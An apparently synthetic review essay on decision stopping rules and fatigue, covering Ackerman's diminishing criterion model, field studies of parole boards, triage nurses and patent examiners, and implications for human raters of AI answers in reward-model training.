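The older view is the discrepancy reduction model, which Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens set out in 1990. In this model, people choose a target level of confidence before they start and work until they reach it. A student who wants a top mark might aim for 90%, and one in a hurry for 60%. Because the target does not change, final confidence should not depend on how long the answer took.

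In many studies the criterion does fall, because people rate their slow answers lower than their quick ones. The model has the same problem with hopeless cases as a fixed bound does.

Ackerman's *A Metacognitive Stopping Rule for Problem Solving* (2013) proposed the diminishing criterion model. In this model, people's confidence rises as they work, but the level they require before answering falls, so they may accept an answer after a minute that they would have found too doubtful after ten seconds. The full version, published in 2014, adds a time limit, at which people give their best answer however unsure they are.

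### Ratings taken during solving

Ackerman tracked changes in confidence by asking people to rate it repeatedly as they worked. Forty-four undergraduates worked on puzzles in which they had to find one word that goes with each of three others. For "pine", "crab" and "sauce", the answer is "apple". A rating scale appeared three seconds into each puzzle and every 15 seconds after that. It ran from having no idea to being sure they had found the word. After typing an answer, the students rated how confident they were that it was correct. Half the students could press a "don't know" button instead of answering.

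People averaged 41.6 seconds per problem without the button and 29.0 seconds with it. They pressed it after 57 seconds on average, so they were not using it to skip problems at a glance. They got 48% right without the button and 57% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Ackerman then sorted each person's problems into quarters by solving time. Confidence rose from the first rating to the last, but final confidence was lower in the slower quarters, with or without the button. In one group, final confidence averaged 33% in the slowest quarter. That group's first ratings in the second-fastest quarter also averaged 33%, but they kept working on those problems. Ackerman concludes that people can accept a level of confidence later that they reject early on.

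A second experiment, with 40 students, used 12 problems for which a wrong answer comes easily to mind. *The Diminishing Criterion Model for metacognitive regulation of time investment* (Ackerman, 2014) lists problems of this kind. If 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? Many people think of 100 minutes, but the answer is 5. Confidence was higher than with the word puzzles, but it still fell as solving time increased. Only six of the 20 people who had the button used it, and having it made no difference to how long the group took.

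### Does the target really fall?

Low confidence in slow answers is weak evidence for a falling target, because a constant target can produce it too. Suppose someone thinks of one possible answer every ten seconds and gives the first that feels at least 50% likely to be right. On easy problems, 60% of the possible answers feel 90% likely to be right. On hard problems, 20% feel 55% likely. All other answers feel far less likely than 50%. If half the problems are easy and half are hard, the results are as follows.

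| Time of the answer | Share of these answers that are to hard problems | Average final confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 25% | 81% |
| 30 seconds | 57% | 70% |
| 50 seconds | 84% | 61% |

Confidence drops by 20 points even though the target stays fixed. This is the metacognitive counterpart of the slow errors that a fixed bound produces when difficulty is mixed. The drop occurs here because each idea arrives all at once, so a good one takes confidence past the target.

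However, the person in the example never gives an answer with less than 50% confidence. Ackerman's participants gave answers they thought were only 33% likely to be right, even when they could have said "don't know". A constant confidence target would have to be very low to allow this, and it would then be odd that people with the same confidence kept working at the start. So the argument depends on the ratings taken during solving, which have their own weaknesses.

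An early rating may not refer to an answer. Someone who has looked at three words for three seconds may feel close to the solution but have nothing to type. They continue because they have no answer yet, so this doesn't show that they would have rejected an answer they rated at 33%. Participants also answered a slightly different question on the early scale than on the final one.

The two averages of 33% also come from different problems. People's first ratings predicted both how long they would take and how confident they would end up, so they may have recognised hard problems early and set a lower target for them. This is the familiar difficulty of distinguishing a bound that falls from one that was low from the start.

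The time limit is another possible explanation besides a falling criterion. A person could require 70% confidence until a minute had passed and then submit whatever answer they had. *It's Time to Opt Out* (Ackerman, 2026) describes the earlier data as showing that, on the hardest problems, confidence started low and stayed about as low while people worked. These problems come closest to showing that people accept a level of confidence they had earlier refused, but they are also the ones on which people would run out of time.

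A cleaner test would follow one answer within a single problem and count how often people reject it, then later submit it with no more confidence than before. Busemeyer and Rapoport could do something like this with medical tests because they controlled the evidence. With word puzzles, the researcher would need to know which answers people were considering and how sure they felt.

Borghans, Meijers and colleagues (2018), in *An economic approach to test-taking*, came close to that by tracking what people would have answered before and after they submitted. The chance of having the right answer rose with time, following the same curve under different incentives. So people who work longer on a problem do make progress, as the rising ratings suggest. The result doesn't show how confident they needed to be before they submitted.

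### A confidence target is not an evidence bound

If the cleaner test showed that people later accept answers they had refused earlier, that would not necessarily mean their decision bound had fallen, because confidence depends on how hard people think the problem is as well as on the evidence for an answer.

Even with a fixed bound, someone can accept a lower chance of being correct than they rejected earlier in the same case. In the earlier mixture of uninformative cases and cases with samples that are right with probability 0.7, someone with a fixed bound of 5 continues after four samples for A, although A is then 81% likely to be correct. If they reach a count of 5 after 25 samples, they stop, although their choice is then only 66% likely to be correct.

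The evidence bound can also rise while the confidence target stays constant. In the other mixture, where samples are right with probability 0.6 or 0.8, someone with a 95% target can stop after four samples that all agree. Once a long delay has made it nearly certain that the case is a hard one, they need a count of 8, which is double the earlier bound.

Ackerman's model is about confidence, so even if it were fully confirmed, it would not refute the fixed-bound account. The distinction may matter less to someone who will rely on the answer, because an answer with a 66% chance of being right is worse than one with an 81% chance, however the person came to accept it.

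Some theories of choice include a confidence target. In *Boundedly rational expected utility theory*, a person deliberates until they are confident enough that they have found the option they would choose after unlimited thought. Because thinking takes time and effort, they can lower the confidence they require as they go. The theory doesn't require them to know exactly what else they could be doing with the time, which seems realistic for long decisions.

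Reported confidence is a further step removed from the evidence. *Confidence Is Influenced by Evidence Accumulation Time in Dynamical Decision Models* uses models in which people continue to process evidence after they have chosen, and in which confidence depends partly on how long the decision took. A rating given after the answer may therefore differ from the confidence that made the person stop. People may also infer from a slow answer that the problem was hard, and give a lower rating as a result. Ackerman objects that the correlation between time and confidence would then be very strong, whereas it is usually moderate (−0.42 in one well-known study of memory). But noisy ratings weaken any correlation, so this objection isn't decisive. The rise in confidence during solving is better evidence that people aren't judging by time alone.

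### Time limits in study

Other research supports the time limit more than the falling target. In three experiments reported in *The puzzle of study time allocation for the most challenging items* (Undorf and Ackerman, 2017), 172 undergraduates studied 60 pairs of words or terms at their own pace and predicted their chance of remembering each pair. They spent longer on pairs they felt less sure of, except that pairs with predictions of 20% or less got about as much time as those between 21% and 40%.

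A time limit would explain this, since the hardest pairs would all reach it. A rival theory is that people quit the hardest pairs early when they notice they are making no progress. If so, more motivated people should quit less readily, and the relation between study time and predictions should become more linear.

Offering five points for a pair instead of one raised study time from 3.6 to 4.4 seconds, and asking people to master every pair, with prizes for the best, raised it from 4.8 to 7.6 seconds. The curve kept its shape in both experiments. When people had only six minutes for all 60 pairs, study time fell from 3.7 to 1.8 seconds and the curve flattened, as expected if the limit had come down. The rival theory had predicted that the curve would become more pronounced.

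A person with a constant target and a time limit would also spend the same amount of time on each of the hardest pairs, so the flat part of the curve doesn't require a falling target. People also spent only two to eight seconds on each pair, which is hardly long deliberation.

### Where the pattern fails

In 2026 Ackerman reported three experiments, one of them a reanalysis of older data, with 596 people in total. In most groups, people earned two points or pence for submitting a right answer and lost two for submitting a wrong one. Most people could also choose an answer, rate their confidence in it, and then withhold it without penalty. The table gives the correlation between time and confidence for submitted answers. A negative correlation means that people tended to be less confident in answers that took them longer.

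| Task and group | Average time per question | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Analogies, students | 30.0 seconds | −0.37 |
| Analogies, paid adults who had to submit every answer | 12.8 seconds | −0.35 |
| Analogies, usual payment | 13.9 seconds | −0.41 |
| Analogies, bonus for efficiency | 11.0 seconds | −0.46 |
| Analogies, losses only | 14.9 seconds | −0.38 |
| General knowledge, "don't know" allowed | 18.6 seconds | 0.06 |
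| General knowledge, every answer submitted | 19.0 seconds | 0.11 |

The falling pattern appeared in every group that solved analogies, such as "chick is to hen as calf is to what?". It did not appear with general-knowledge questions, such as how many keys a piano has, and Ackerman accepts that the criterion does not seem to fall in that task. Nobody has a settled explanation for the difference. Olschewski and colleagues recently tried to flatten a falling relation experimentally but, according to Ackerman, ran into difficulties. For now, the model fits some tasks and not others, and it does not predict which ones it will fit.

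People who could earn a bonus for more than four correct answers a minute worked about a fifth faster than those on the usual payment, with no significant loss of accuracy or confidence. The correlation did not differ significantly between the groups either. In 2014, however, Ackerman found that people lowered their criterion more steeply when incentives were low or time was short. The later result suggests that people can also respond to an incentive for speed by wasting less time, at least when they have some to spare.

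Average confidence in withheld answers was between 30% and 47%, depending on the group, and did not change with thinking time. Ackerman treats this as a third stopping rule, in which people give up if their confidence is below a constant level. I am cautious about that interpretation for two reasons.

The payments could explain this more simply. With two points at stake either way, submitting an answer loses points on average whenever confidence is below 50%, however long the answer took. People also chose whether to submit after they had finished thinking, so we can't tell from their choices when they would have given up midway. If their standard for submitting had fallen with time, they would have had especially low confidence in the slow answers they withheld, but they didn't. People may stop thinking at lower confidence as time passes and still keep the same standard for submitting.

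### Other populations and stubborn solvers

Ackerman, Binah-Pollak and Lauterman (2023), in *Metacognitive Effort Regulation across Cultures*, gave 30 shape puzzles to 74 Chinese students, 143 Israeli students and 77 adults from Europe and North America. All three groups spent longer on answers they were less sure of, and the curve levelled off much as it did in the study-time experiments. The Chinese students took more than twice as long as the Western group and solved about 50% more puzzles, but got fewer right per minute. These differences may not be cultural, since both student groups came from selective engineering programmes and the Western adults came from an online panel. The researchers recorded only final confidence, so the study extends the curve to new groups but doesn't test whether people lower their target confidence as they think.

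Ackerman, Torgovitsky and Yom-Tov (2020), in *Using confidence and consensuality to predict time invested in problem solving*, also tested the model's curved relation in real web searches, and Ackerman counts the results as support. Because Ackerman is an author on all these tests of the model, the evidence would be stronger if an independent group had repeated the ratings during solving.

Some people hardly compromise at all. Coldren (2023), in *Conditions under which college students cease learning*, asked 67 students to work out which feature of some abstract figures was correct. One problem had no correct feature, and the feedback was unrelated to their choices. They could quit whenever they liked, but 69% carried on to the maximum of 64 trials. In a second group, told to continue until they felt confident of the solution, 74% did so. Across five experiments, quitting became more common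 only when Coldren changed the time demands or made rewards scarcer. Lack of progress alone did not make most people stop, at least when they lost little by continuing.

### What carries over from the two-second models

The opportunity cost of time plausibly also applies to decisions that take minutes. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2018), in *Risky Decisions and the Opportunity Cost of Time*, varied that cost in a laboratory experiment and argue that making more mistakes in slower choices is compatible with rational behaviour. Their argument does not depend on a decision lasting two seconds. Borghans and colleagues also found that people adjusted their time on test questions when the incentives changed.

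Inference about difficulty should also occur over minutes of thought, though it may require less delay. People watching dots or arrows learn that a case is hard mainly by failing to reach an answer. When they read a problem, they can often tell within seconds that it is hard, as the first confidence ratings suggest, and can lower their expectations before doing much work.

The assumption of a steady flow of independent samples is much harder to defend. In the word puzzle, ten wrong ideas may bring a person no closer to "apple", and then the word comes to mind, fits all three clues and solves the puzzle, so the drift rate isn't constant. People also choose what to think about next, so a wrong start can affect all the ideas that follow.

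People also repeat themselves as they think. Suppose someone has five considerations in favour of A, each right with probability 0.6, but two of them merely restate others. Counting all five gives odds of 7.6 to 1, or 88%, while counting only the three separate ones gives 3.4 to 1, or 77%. An experimenter who presents the evidence on a screen can rule out this repetition. In a long deliberation, a rising count may partly reflect it, so a person could reach even a fixed bound with weaker evidence than the bound is supposed to guarantee.

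The methods don't transfer easily either, because these participants solved only 12 to 60 problems each, far too few to estimate a bound from response times. They also didn't think for very long. Among 44 people in the 2014 data who both submitted and withheld answers, each person's slowest submitted answer took 75 seconds on average. A twenty-minute decision with breaks, notes and rereading differs from these word puzzles about as much as the puzzles differ from the moving-dot tasks.

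## Do fatigue and waiting cases lower the criterion?

People who decide case after case, such as nurses on a telephone line, parole judges or raters of AI answers, may get careless towards the end of a session. At least three changes could look like carelessness. The bound may fall faster within each case, or it may start lower and stay at that level. Or the bound may stay the same over the session, but the evidence gets weaker because a tired person takes in less from each moment of looking.

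### Telling the three apart

Suppose a rested person uses a fixed bound of 5, with samples that are right 60% of the time. The table compares this person with three tired ones. The first starts every case with a bound of 3. The second starts at 5 but lowers the bound by one after every five samples. The third keeps the bound at 5, but the samples are right only 56% of the time.

| | Right overall | Average samples | Right after 5 samples | Right after 15 samples |
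|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 88% | 19.2 | 88% | 88% |
| Bound starts lower | 77% | 8.1 | 77% | 77% |
| Bound falls faster | 79% | 10.6 | 88% | 77% |
| Evidence is weaker | 77% | 22.5 | 77% | 77% |

All three tired people make about twice as many mistakes as the rested one. Weaker evidence is the easiest cause to recognise because it makes decisions slower, while a bound that starts lower or falls faster makes them quicker. To tell the two bound changes apart, a researcher has to compare quick and slow decisions on equally hard cases.

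Real data are harder to interpret because occasional lapses of attention can make slow answers less accurate even with a fixed bound, and the bound and the quality of the samples can drop together. Someone whose bound drops to 4 while their samples drop to 56% is right 72% of the time after about 15 samples. They are faster than the rested person, which suggests a lower bound, but the change in bound accounts for only about a third of the lost accuracy.

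The fatigue studies below fitted models whose bounds stay fixed within a decision. If a tired person's bound fell faster, the fit would probably show this as a lower fixed bound.

### Hard work and lost sleep

Lin, Saunders and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Effort Manipulations Reduce Response Caution*, tested 686 people in four preregistered studies. In one session, participants counted two kinds of squares in a task that got harder whenever they answered correctly. In another, about a week earlier or later, they watched a five-minute wildlife video. After each, they did 180 trials of the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word that may spell a different colour. They rated their fatigue at 4.9 out of 7 after the counting and 2.1 after the video.

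Across the four studies, the bound was 0.15 standard deviations lower after the hard task, a small effect. The Bayes factors were 29 to 1 for a change in the bound and about 17 to 1 against a change in the drift rate. Results from the individual studies were less consistent.

| Length of the hard task | Participants | Change in bound | Change in drift rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Online workers | −0.32 | +0.03 |
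| 10 minutes | Online workers | −0.13 | −0.05 |
| 15 minutes | Students | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| 20 minutes | Students | −0.22 | −0.14 |

The changes are in standard deviations. The bound fell most after the shortest task, whereas one would expect it to fall most after the longest if fatigue built up with work. The drift rate fell more in the two longer studies, but these also used different participants, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. Lin and colleagues think people who have just worked hard lose interest in making further effort. That could happen within five minutes, and it may differ from the tiredness people feel at the end of a working day.

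Another of their results hints at a falling bound. The estimated bound was much lower on trials where the word and the colour conflicted, although people could not have known which kind of trial was coming. Ritz and colleagues traced the same pattern to a bound that falls during every decision. But conflict can also make the drift rate change during a trial, so the result is only suggestive. It also doesn't show whether the bound fell more steeply when people were tired.

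Studies of sleep loss point more towards weaker evidence. In *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation*, Schlitter, Beauchamps and colleagues (2026) kept 40 adults in a laboratory for four days and tested them at ten each morning, after a normal night, a night without sleep, a three-hour night and an eight-hour night. Participants held down a mouse button and released it only if a picture met a rule. The easier rule concerned the picture's colour, and the harder one concerned both its colour and whether it showed something living.

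Errors and response times both rose after the sleepless night. In the easier version, neither the bound nor the drift rate changed significantly. In the harder version, the drift rate fell after the sleepless night and was still low after a night with three hours' sleep, while the bound was lower only after the three-hour night. I would not put much weight on the lower bound. Schlitter and colleagues report a test statistic for it (F = 2.20) that would normally correspond to a p-value of about 0.10, not the 0.04 they give, and each person completed fewer than 150 trials across all the tasks. There was also no control group that slept normally. They note that earlier studies disagree about the bound, with some finding that people became more cautious without sleep.

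The effect on drift rate, the rate at which people accumulate information, has better support. In *Diffusion model for one-choice reaction-time tasks*, Ratcliff and Van Dongen studied tasks in which people respond when something appears. Sleep-deprived people's drift rates followed independent predictions of their alertness. An earlier experiment, *Sleep deprivation affects multiple distinct cognitive processes* (2009), asked people to judge whether a number of items was large or small. Its results suggested that lost sleep impairs several cognitive processes at once.

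Attention also declines over a single long session. In *Mental Fatigue Modulates Dynamic Adaptation to Perceptual Demand in Speeded Detection*, 37 people watched for faint and strong signals for 24 minutes. They became worse at telling whether a signal was present, particularly a faint one, but no more or less inclined to report one. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* found that sensitivity fell by about 1.1 standard deviations over 18 minutes. With regular feedback on performance, it fell by 0.4, so part of the loss seems to depend on motivation.

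In that second experiment people also grew more reluctant to report a signal. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* explains that researchers disagree about how much of the decline on such tasks comes from this reluctance and how much from lost sensitivity. The reluctance is a preference for one answer over the other, though researchers usually call it a more conservative criterion. A tired inspector who says "nothing there" more often may be deciding on less evidence than before, or on just as much.

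Practice complicates any comparison between the start and end of a session. *Mechanisms of Training-Related Change in Processing Speed* found that over 20 training sessions, people's drift rates rose and their bounds fell considerably. Someone who needs less evidence by the fortieth case may therefore be more practised, more tired, or both.

### Later items in a reasoning test

The same problem arises in *Individual Differences in Problem-Solving Behavior in Reasoning Tests* (von Gugelberg, 2026), which tracked the eye movements of 300 people as they solved puzzles made of geometric figures. Each puzzle showed a three-by-three grid with one figure missing and eight possible answers below it. People had up to two minutes per puzzle and 30 minutes in total, and the screen showed the time remaining. The puzzles did not get steadily harder, so a puzzle's position in the test was largely unrelated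 to its difficulty.

Accuracy did not fall on later puzzles, although people spent slightly less time on them and a smaller share of that time looking at the grid. Those changes could mean that people settled for less examination as the test went on, but they also waited for a larger share of their time before first looking at the answers. Better reasoners tend to solve the puzzle before consulting the answers. Von Gugelberg sees little sign of people giving up and suggests that some had learned what kinds of rule to look for.

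But accuracy can stay steady even if the bound falls. In the random walk, a person whose samples improve from 60% to 62% correct can lower the bound from 5 to 4 and still be right 88% of the time. Opposite changes in different people could also cancel out in the average, because participants differed more in how they changed over the test than in how they responded to difficulty.

### Parole hearings

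The best-known field evidence for decision fatigue comes from Israeli parole boards. In 2011 Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 rulings by eight experienced judges. Two food breaks divided each judge's day into three sessions. About 65% of rulings favoured the prisoner at the start of a session. The share fell to nearly zero by the end and returned to about 65% after a break. The researchers suggested that judges who had made many decisions defaulted to the easy choice of leaving the prisoner where they were.

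This interpretation holds only if the cases were heard in a nearly random order. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in the same year that they were not. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. Those prisoners won about 15% of their cases, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer.

Andreas Glöckner raised a different problem in 2016. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes on average and unfavourable ones about five. If a judge avoids starting a case that looks long just before a break, the last cases in a session will mostly be short, and so mostly refusals. Glöckner's simulations showed that such planning could produce part of the drop in favourable rulings without any fatigue. He concluded that the original analysis had overestimated the effect, though a smaller effect may still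 exist.

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) report in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* that later work on courts has had mixed results. They mention an unpublished replication that found a weaker effect. Even the full effect would not show that judges required less evidence, because nobody knows which rulings were correct. A growing preference for refusal could produce it even if the judges considered each case as thoroughly as before.

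### Decision fatigue in health care

Most of the other studies are from health care, which accounts for 13 of the 23 articles in *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue*. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites two studies in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shifts went on and more opioids for back pain towards the end of the day. At an orthopaedic clinic, surgeons scheduled operations for about 40% of the patients they saw first in a half-day shift and about 20% of those they saw last.

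The most careful test so far, by Andersson and colleagues, found no evidence of decision fatigue. Emil Persson, who led the orthopaedic study, also worked on it. The team used records from a Swedish telephone service where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs to be seen. They explored one set of records, fixed their hypotheses and exclusion rules, and then tested the hypotheses on new records of 231,076 calls handled by 174 nurses.

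The study's best comparison used the hours when morning and afternoon shifts overlapped. Nurses on the morning shift had worked for six and a half hours and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for little more than half an hour. The service assigned callers to whoever was free, so both groups dealt with similar patients.

The researchers expected tired nurses to gather less information and rely more on habit, rating each type of complaint as they usually do. In the random walk, lowering the bound has this effect if a person starts one step towards the usual answer. If the evidence favours that answer in half the cases, the person gives it 56% of the time with a bound of 5 and 64% of the time with a bound of 3. The lower bound therefore raises the odds of the usual answer by a factor of about 1.4.

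The observed odds were 1.07 times as high for the tired nurses (95% interval 0.94 to 1.20), and their urgency ratings were 0.05 standard deviations higher. A second comparison, between calls just before and just after a break, gave small differences in the opposite direction. In all four tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely under the hypothesis of no effect as under the alternative.

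Calls taken by the tired nurses were about 17 seconds shorter in the first comparison and about 17 seconds longer in the second, so there is no consistent sign that they hurried or slowed down.

Andersson and colleagues would have found an apparent effect of fatigue if they had measured it by time of day, as many earlier studies did. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 15% of calls at eight in the morning, 19% at six in the evening and 21% at midnight. But different people call at different hours, and other clinics close in the evening, so the rise may not be due to fatigue.

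The null result is narrower than the number of calls suggests. The main comparisons used about 9,600 and 3,800 calls, and the researchers did not measure fatigue directly or check whether the ratings were correct. A decision support system also guided nurses through the symptoms, which may have kept their questioning thorough when they were tired. The researchers could have missed a small drop in the bound, but they probably would have noticed a drop from 5 to 3, at least if nurses lean towards their usual ratings as strongly as the person in the example.

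### How a queue changes the cost of time

Waiting cases could lower the criterion even if the decision-maker is not tired, because each further moment spent on one case also delays everyone who is waiting. This applies only if the delay does them some harm.

Suppose a right answer earns one point, and each sample deducts 0.007 points for every unfinished case, including the current one. Each sample favors the right answer 60% of the time. With no other cases waiting, raising the bound from 4 to 5 adds about 4.9 percentage points of accuracy but takes 5.8 more samples. This gains 0.0084 points per extra sample, slightly more than the 0.007 deducted. One waiting case doubles the deduction to 0.014, which is more than the extra accuracy gains.

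| Cases waiting | Cost of each sample | Best bound | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.007 | 5 | 88% |
| 1 | 0.014 | 3 | 77% |
| 2 or 3 | 0.021 or 0.028 | 2 | 69% |
| 4 | 0.035 | 1 | 60% |

A queue of constant length lowers the bound from the start of a case but keeps it flat. If the queue grows during the case, the bound should fall. For example, a person who starts with nobody waiting and sees another case arrive after ten samples should then be willing to accept a lead of 3 that they had just turned down. The bound should also fall if each extra minute of delay does more harm than the one before, as it might for a patient in pain.

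### Hospitals and patent offices

In *Impact of Workload on Service Time and Patient Safety* (2009), Diwas KC and Christian Terwiesch used hospital records to examine both speed and quality. When the load on staff who moved patients around the hospital rose by 20%, they took 30 seconds less per trip. In heart and chest surgery, a 10% higher load went with stays two days shorter. But each 1% increase in "overwork", meaning long periods of heavy load, lengthened stays by about six hours, and a 10% increase went with a 2% higher likelihood of death.

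The two effects on speed fit the idea that a queue lowers the criterion while prolonged strain makes the work less efficient. However, the length of a hospital stay also depends on beds, staffing and how fast the patient heals. A doctor who discharges someone two days early may have accepted weaker evidence of recovery, or may have arranged the same tests sooner. The records can't distinguish between these because they don't include what the doctor knew when making the decision.

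Financial analysts' forecasts are closer to pure judgement. One study in the integrative review covered 605,835 earnings forecasts and found that analysts were less accurate and relied more on simple rules when they issued many forecasts in a day. The lower accuracy could come from tiredness, less time for each forecast or companies that were harder to predict.

Patent examination comes closest to showing what evidence a person had gathered before deciding. An examiner searches for earlier inventions that would justify rejecting an application, and if the search finds none, the applicant normally gets the patent. In the United States, each promotion cuts the time an examiner is allowed per application, usually by a tenth or slightly more, so a senior examiner gets about half as long as a junior one.

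Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman followed examiners through these promotions in a 2017 paper, *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* After a promotion, examiners cited less earlier work and made fewer of the rejections that take a long time to prepare. They also granted more patents, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. Because the study compares each examiner before and after promotion, lasting differences between lenient and strict examiners can't explain these changes, though experience and seniority also change with promotion and could contribute.

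The citations show that examiners gathered less evidence when they had less time, but not the order in which they found it or what they would have accepted an hour earlier on the same application. An examiner who plans a short search would leave the same record as one who starts a thorough search and loses patience halfway. Field studies of workload almost never observe the evidence at the moment of stopping, so they can show that people speed up, and sometimes that quality suffers, but not how the decision bound changes over time.

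## What a falling criterion would mean for judges of long AI answers

AI companies pay people to compare, rate and approve the output of their models. In a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these picks, and the company trains the AI to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Other judges compare answers to find the best of several models, or approve a model's code before anyone uses it. Researchers also check automated judges against human verdicts, so people's mistakes can spread to the automated judgments too.

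### How long judges take and how often they agree

In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of models on tasks from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts compare pieces of work without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted 220 tasks three times, and three experts judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

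Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, paid five experts to rank research reports by AI systems, three at a time. Each set of three took 45 to 50 minutes, and two experts agreed on 55% of the pairs of reports. A pair counted as a disagreement if only one of the two experts called it a tie. Hwang and colleagues report 82.9% agreement when these one-sided ties get half credit, but that is hard to reconcile with the 55% figure, since half credit for every disagreement would raise agreement only to 77.5%. Agreement was lower when the systems were close in quality.

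If one answer in each pair is really better and experts make mistakes independently, 71% agreement means that each expert picks the better one about 82% of the time. But some of the disagreement comes from differences in taste, not mistakes. In Hwang and colleagues' study, for example, one expert's rankings followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another gave much more weight to whether the citations supported the claims.

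### Changes over a session or under a backlog

Few studies follow judges through a session, and their results differ. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, a 2026 study, three people labelled the sentiment of texts in batches. On average, they gave the same label 1.4 to 1.5 times in a row in the training batch and 1.7 to 1.9 times by the last batches, where agreement also fell most steeply. The trend was clear for only two of the three. The longer runs might mean that people had stopped thinking about each text, but a change in the texts could have the same effect. If three labels come in random order, runs average 1.5 when the labels are equally common and 1.8 when one makes up 60% of cases and the others 20% each.

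*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) found no such drift. Judges picked which of two documents looked human, and their choices were almost the same early, midway and late in a session. The fastest quarter of the answers, which took less than 10.6 seconds, were close to chance, while slower readers showed a clearer preference. Someone who decides very quickly may not have read enough to have much evidence.

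Judges may also speed up for harmless reasons. *Howzat?* (2024) concluded from reading speeds that people comparing programming hints probably did not read most of them in full, but they had already seen some of the hints.

The data on workload are better for code review. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 28% to 42% and comments per review fell by 22%. The median time between when a change was submitted and when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half.

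Yu and colleagues think reviewers inspected the code less as their workload grew, but they inferred the backlog from the delays and could not see how long anyone spent reading. Reviewers also have less to comment on when they approve a change, so we would expect comments to fall as approvals rise. Approval of human-written code fell over the same months, which suggests that reviewers came to trust AI code in particular. Without a measure of the code's quality, we can't tell whether that trust was misplaced.

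*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out to double its output with AI. The number of changes per reviewer doubled, and people increasingly approved them without comment. Yet engineers did not later have to reverse or repair a larger share of changes. Automated reviewers, which soon covered more changes than people did, may have caught the faults, or many changes may have needed little checking. Faults that nobody noticed would not show up in these figures.

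Deadlines can also keep people from gathering evidence at all. In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), three teams worked with AI assistants under time pressure, and reading the output was the first thing they put off. Two of the teams said they had "plowed ahead instead of vetting".

No published study seems to have tested whether people who judge long AI answers require less evidence as a single comparison goes on. Existing data are unlikely to settle the question, since the standard datasets of human preferences do not include response times (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026, *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*). Reporting on the judges is also sparse. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, reviewed 284 papers that used human evaluations of long generated texts. Only 6% of the papers described filtering out low-quality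 responses, and only about half of those with several judges reported how often the judges agreed. The predictions below are therefore inferred from experiments with dots, tokens and medical tests, most of which involved decisions of a few seconds.

### What each account predicts

Suppose a judge reads two answers passage by passage, and each passage gives evidence for one answer or the other. The judge can stop before the end, or reread passages and check sources.

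| | A flaw near the start | A flaw near the end | Slow verdicts on equally hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bound | Counts in full | Missed if earlier passages have already settled the choice | As accurate as quick ones |
| Collapsing bound | Counts in full | Often missed in close comparisons too | Less accurate than quick ones |
| Urgency gating | Has mostly faded | Counts most, if the judge gets that far | Depend mainly on the last passages read |

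With a fixed bound, slow verdicts are less accurate on average only because hard comparisons tend to take longer. A collapsing bound adds errors to the longest and closest comparisons.

Urgency gating has to be adapted before it applies to reading, because a memory that lasts a quarter of a second in a moving-dot task can't describe someone comparing reports for an hour. In a version for reading, each new passage might reduce the weight of all earlier ones by a fifth. After ten passages, the first would count 13% as much as the last, and a judge who read answer A and then answer B would be swayed mostly by the end of B. Ordinary forgetting would have the same effect without urgency, so greater weight on the last passages would be evidence of leak rather than of a growing push to respond.

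### A thousand comparisons

Suppose a judge makes 1,000 comparisons, and each piece of evidence is right with probability 0.6. The judge settles 700 of them quickly, at a count of 5, and is right 88% of the time. The other 300 take so long that the judge accepts a count of 2, and is right 69% of the time. Overall, 83% of the labels are correct.

More than half of the mistakes, about 92 out of 174, are in the slow 30% of comparisons. A judge who always waited for a count of 5 would have made about 116 mistakes, so the falling bound adds about 57, all in slow comparisons.

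The overall figures would not reveal this. Two such judges who were slow on the same comparisons would agree 73% of the time, the same rate as two judges who were right about 84% of the time whether they were quick or slow.

Slow comparisons may also be where good labels matter most for training. Once a model rarely makes obvious mistakes, it can improve only by learning from smaller differences between its answers, which take longer to judge. A standard reward model treats all labels alike, although those from slow comparisons are much weaker evidence. Matching the reliability of one judge who is right 88% of the time would take a majority vote of nine independent judges who are each right 69% of the time.

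A fixed bound could produce the same error rates. If the evidence in the slow comparisons is right only 54% of the time, a judge who always waits for a count of 5 will also be right in 69% of them. The two cases differ in how many more samples the judge would need to be more accurate. A judge who has stopped at a count of 2 because of a falling bound needs about 15 more samples, on average, to reach 5 and be right 88% of the time. With the weaker evidence, the judge would have to raise the bound from 5 to about 13 to be right that often, which would raise the average number of samples from 24 to 127. A company that sees many errors in slow comparisons therefore needs to know the cause before it asks judges to be more patient.

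### Inferring strength of preference from response time

A pick shows which answer a judge prefers but not by how much. Several research groups want to estimate strength of preference from response time, on the theory that people decide faster when they have a strong preference. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a drift-diffusion model with a fixed bound, a, in which

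strength of preference = a × average choice / average decision time

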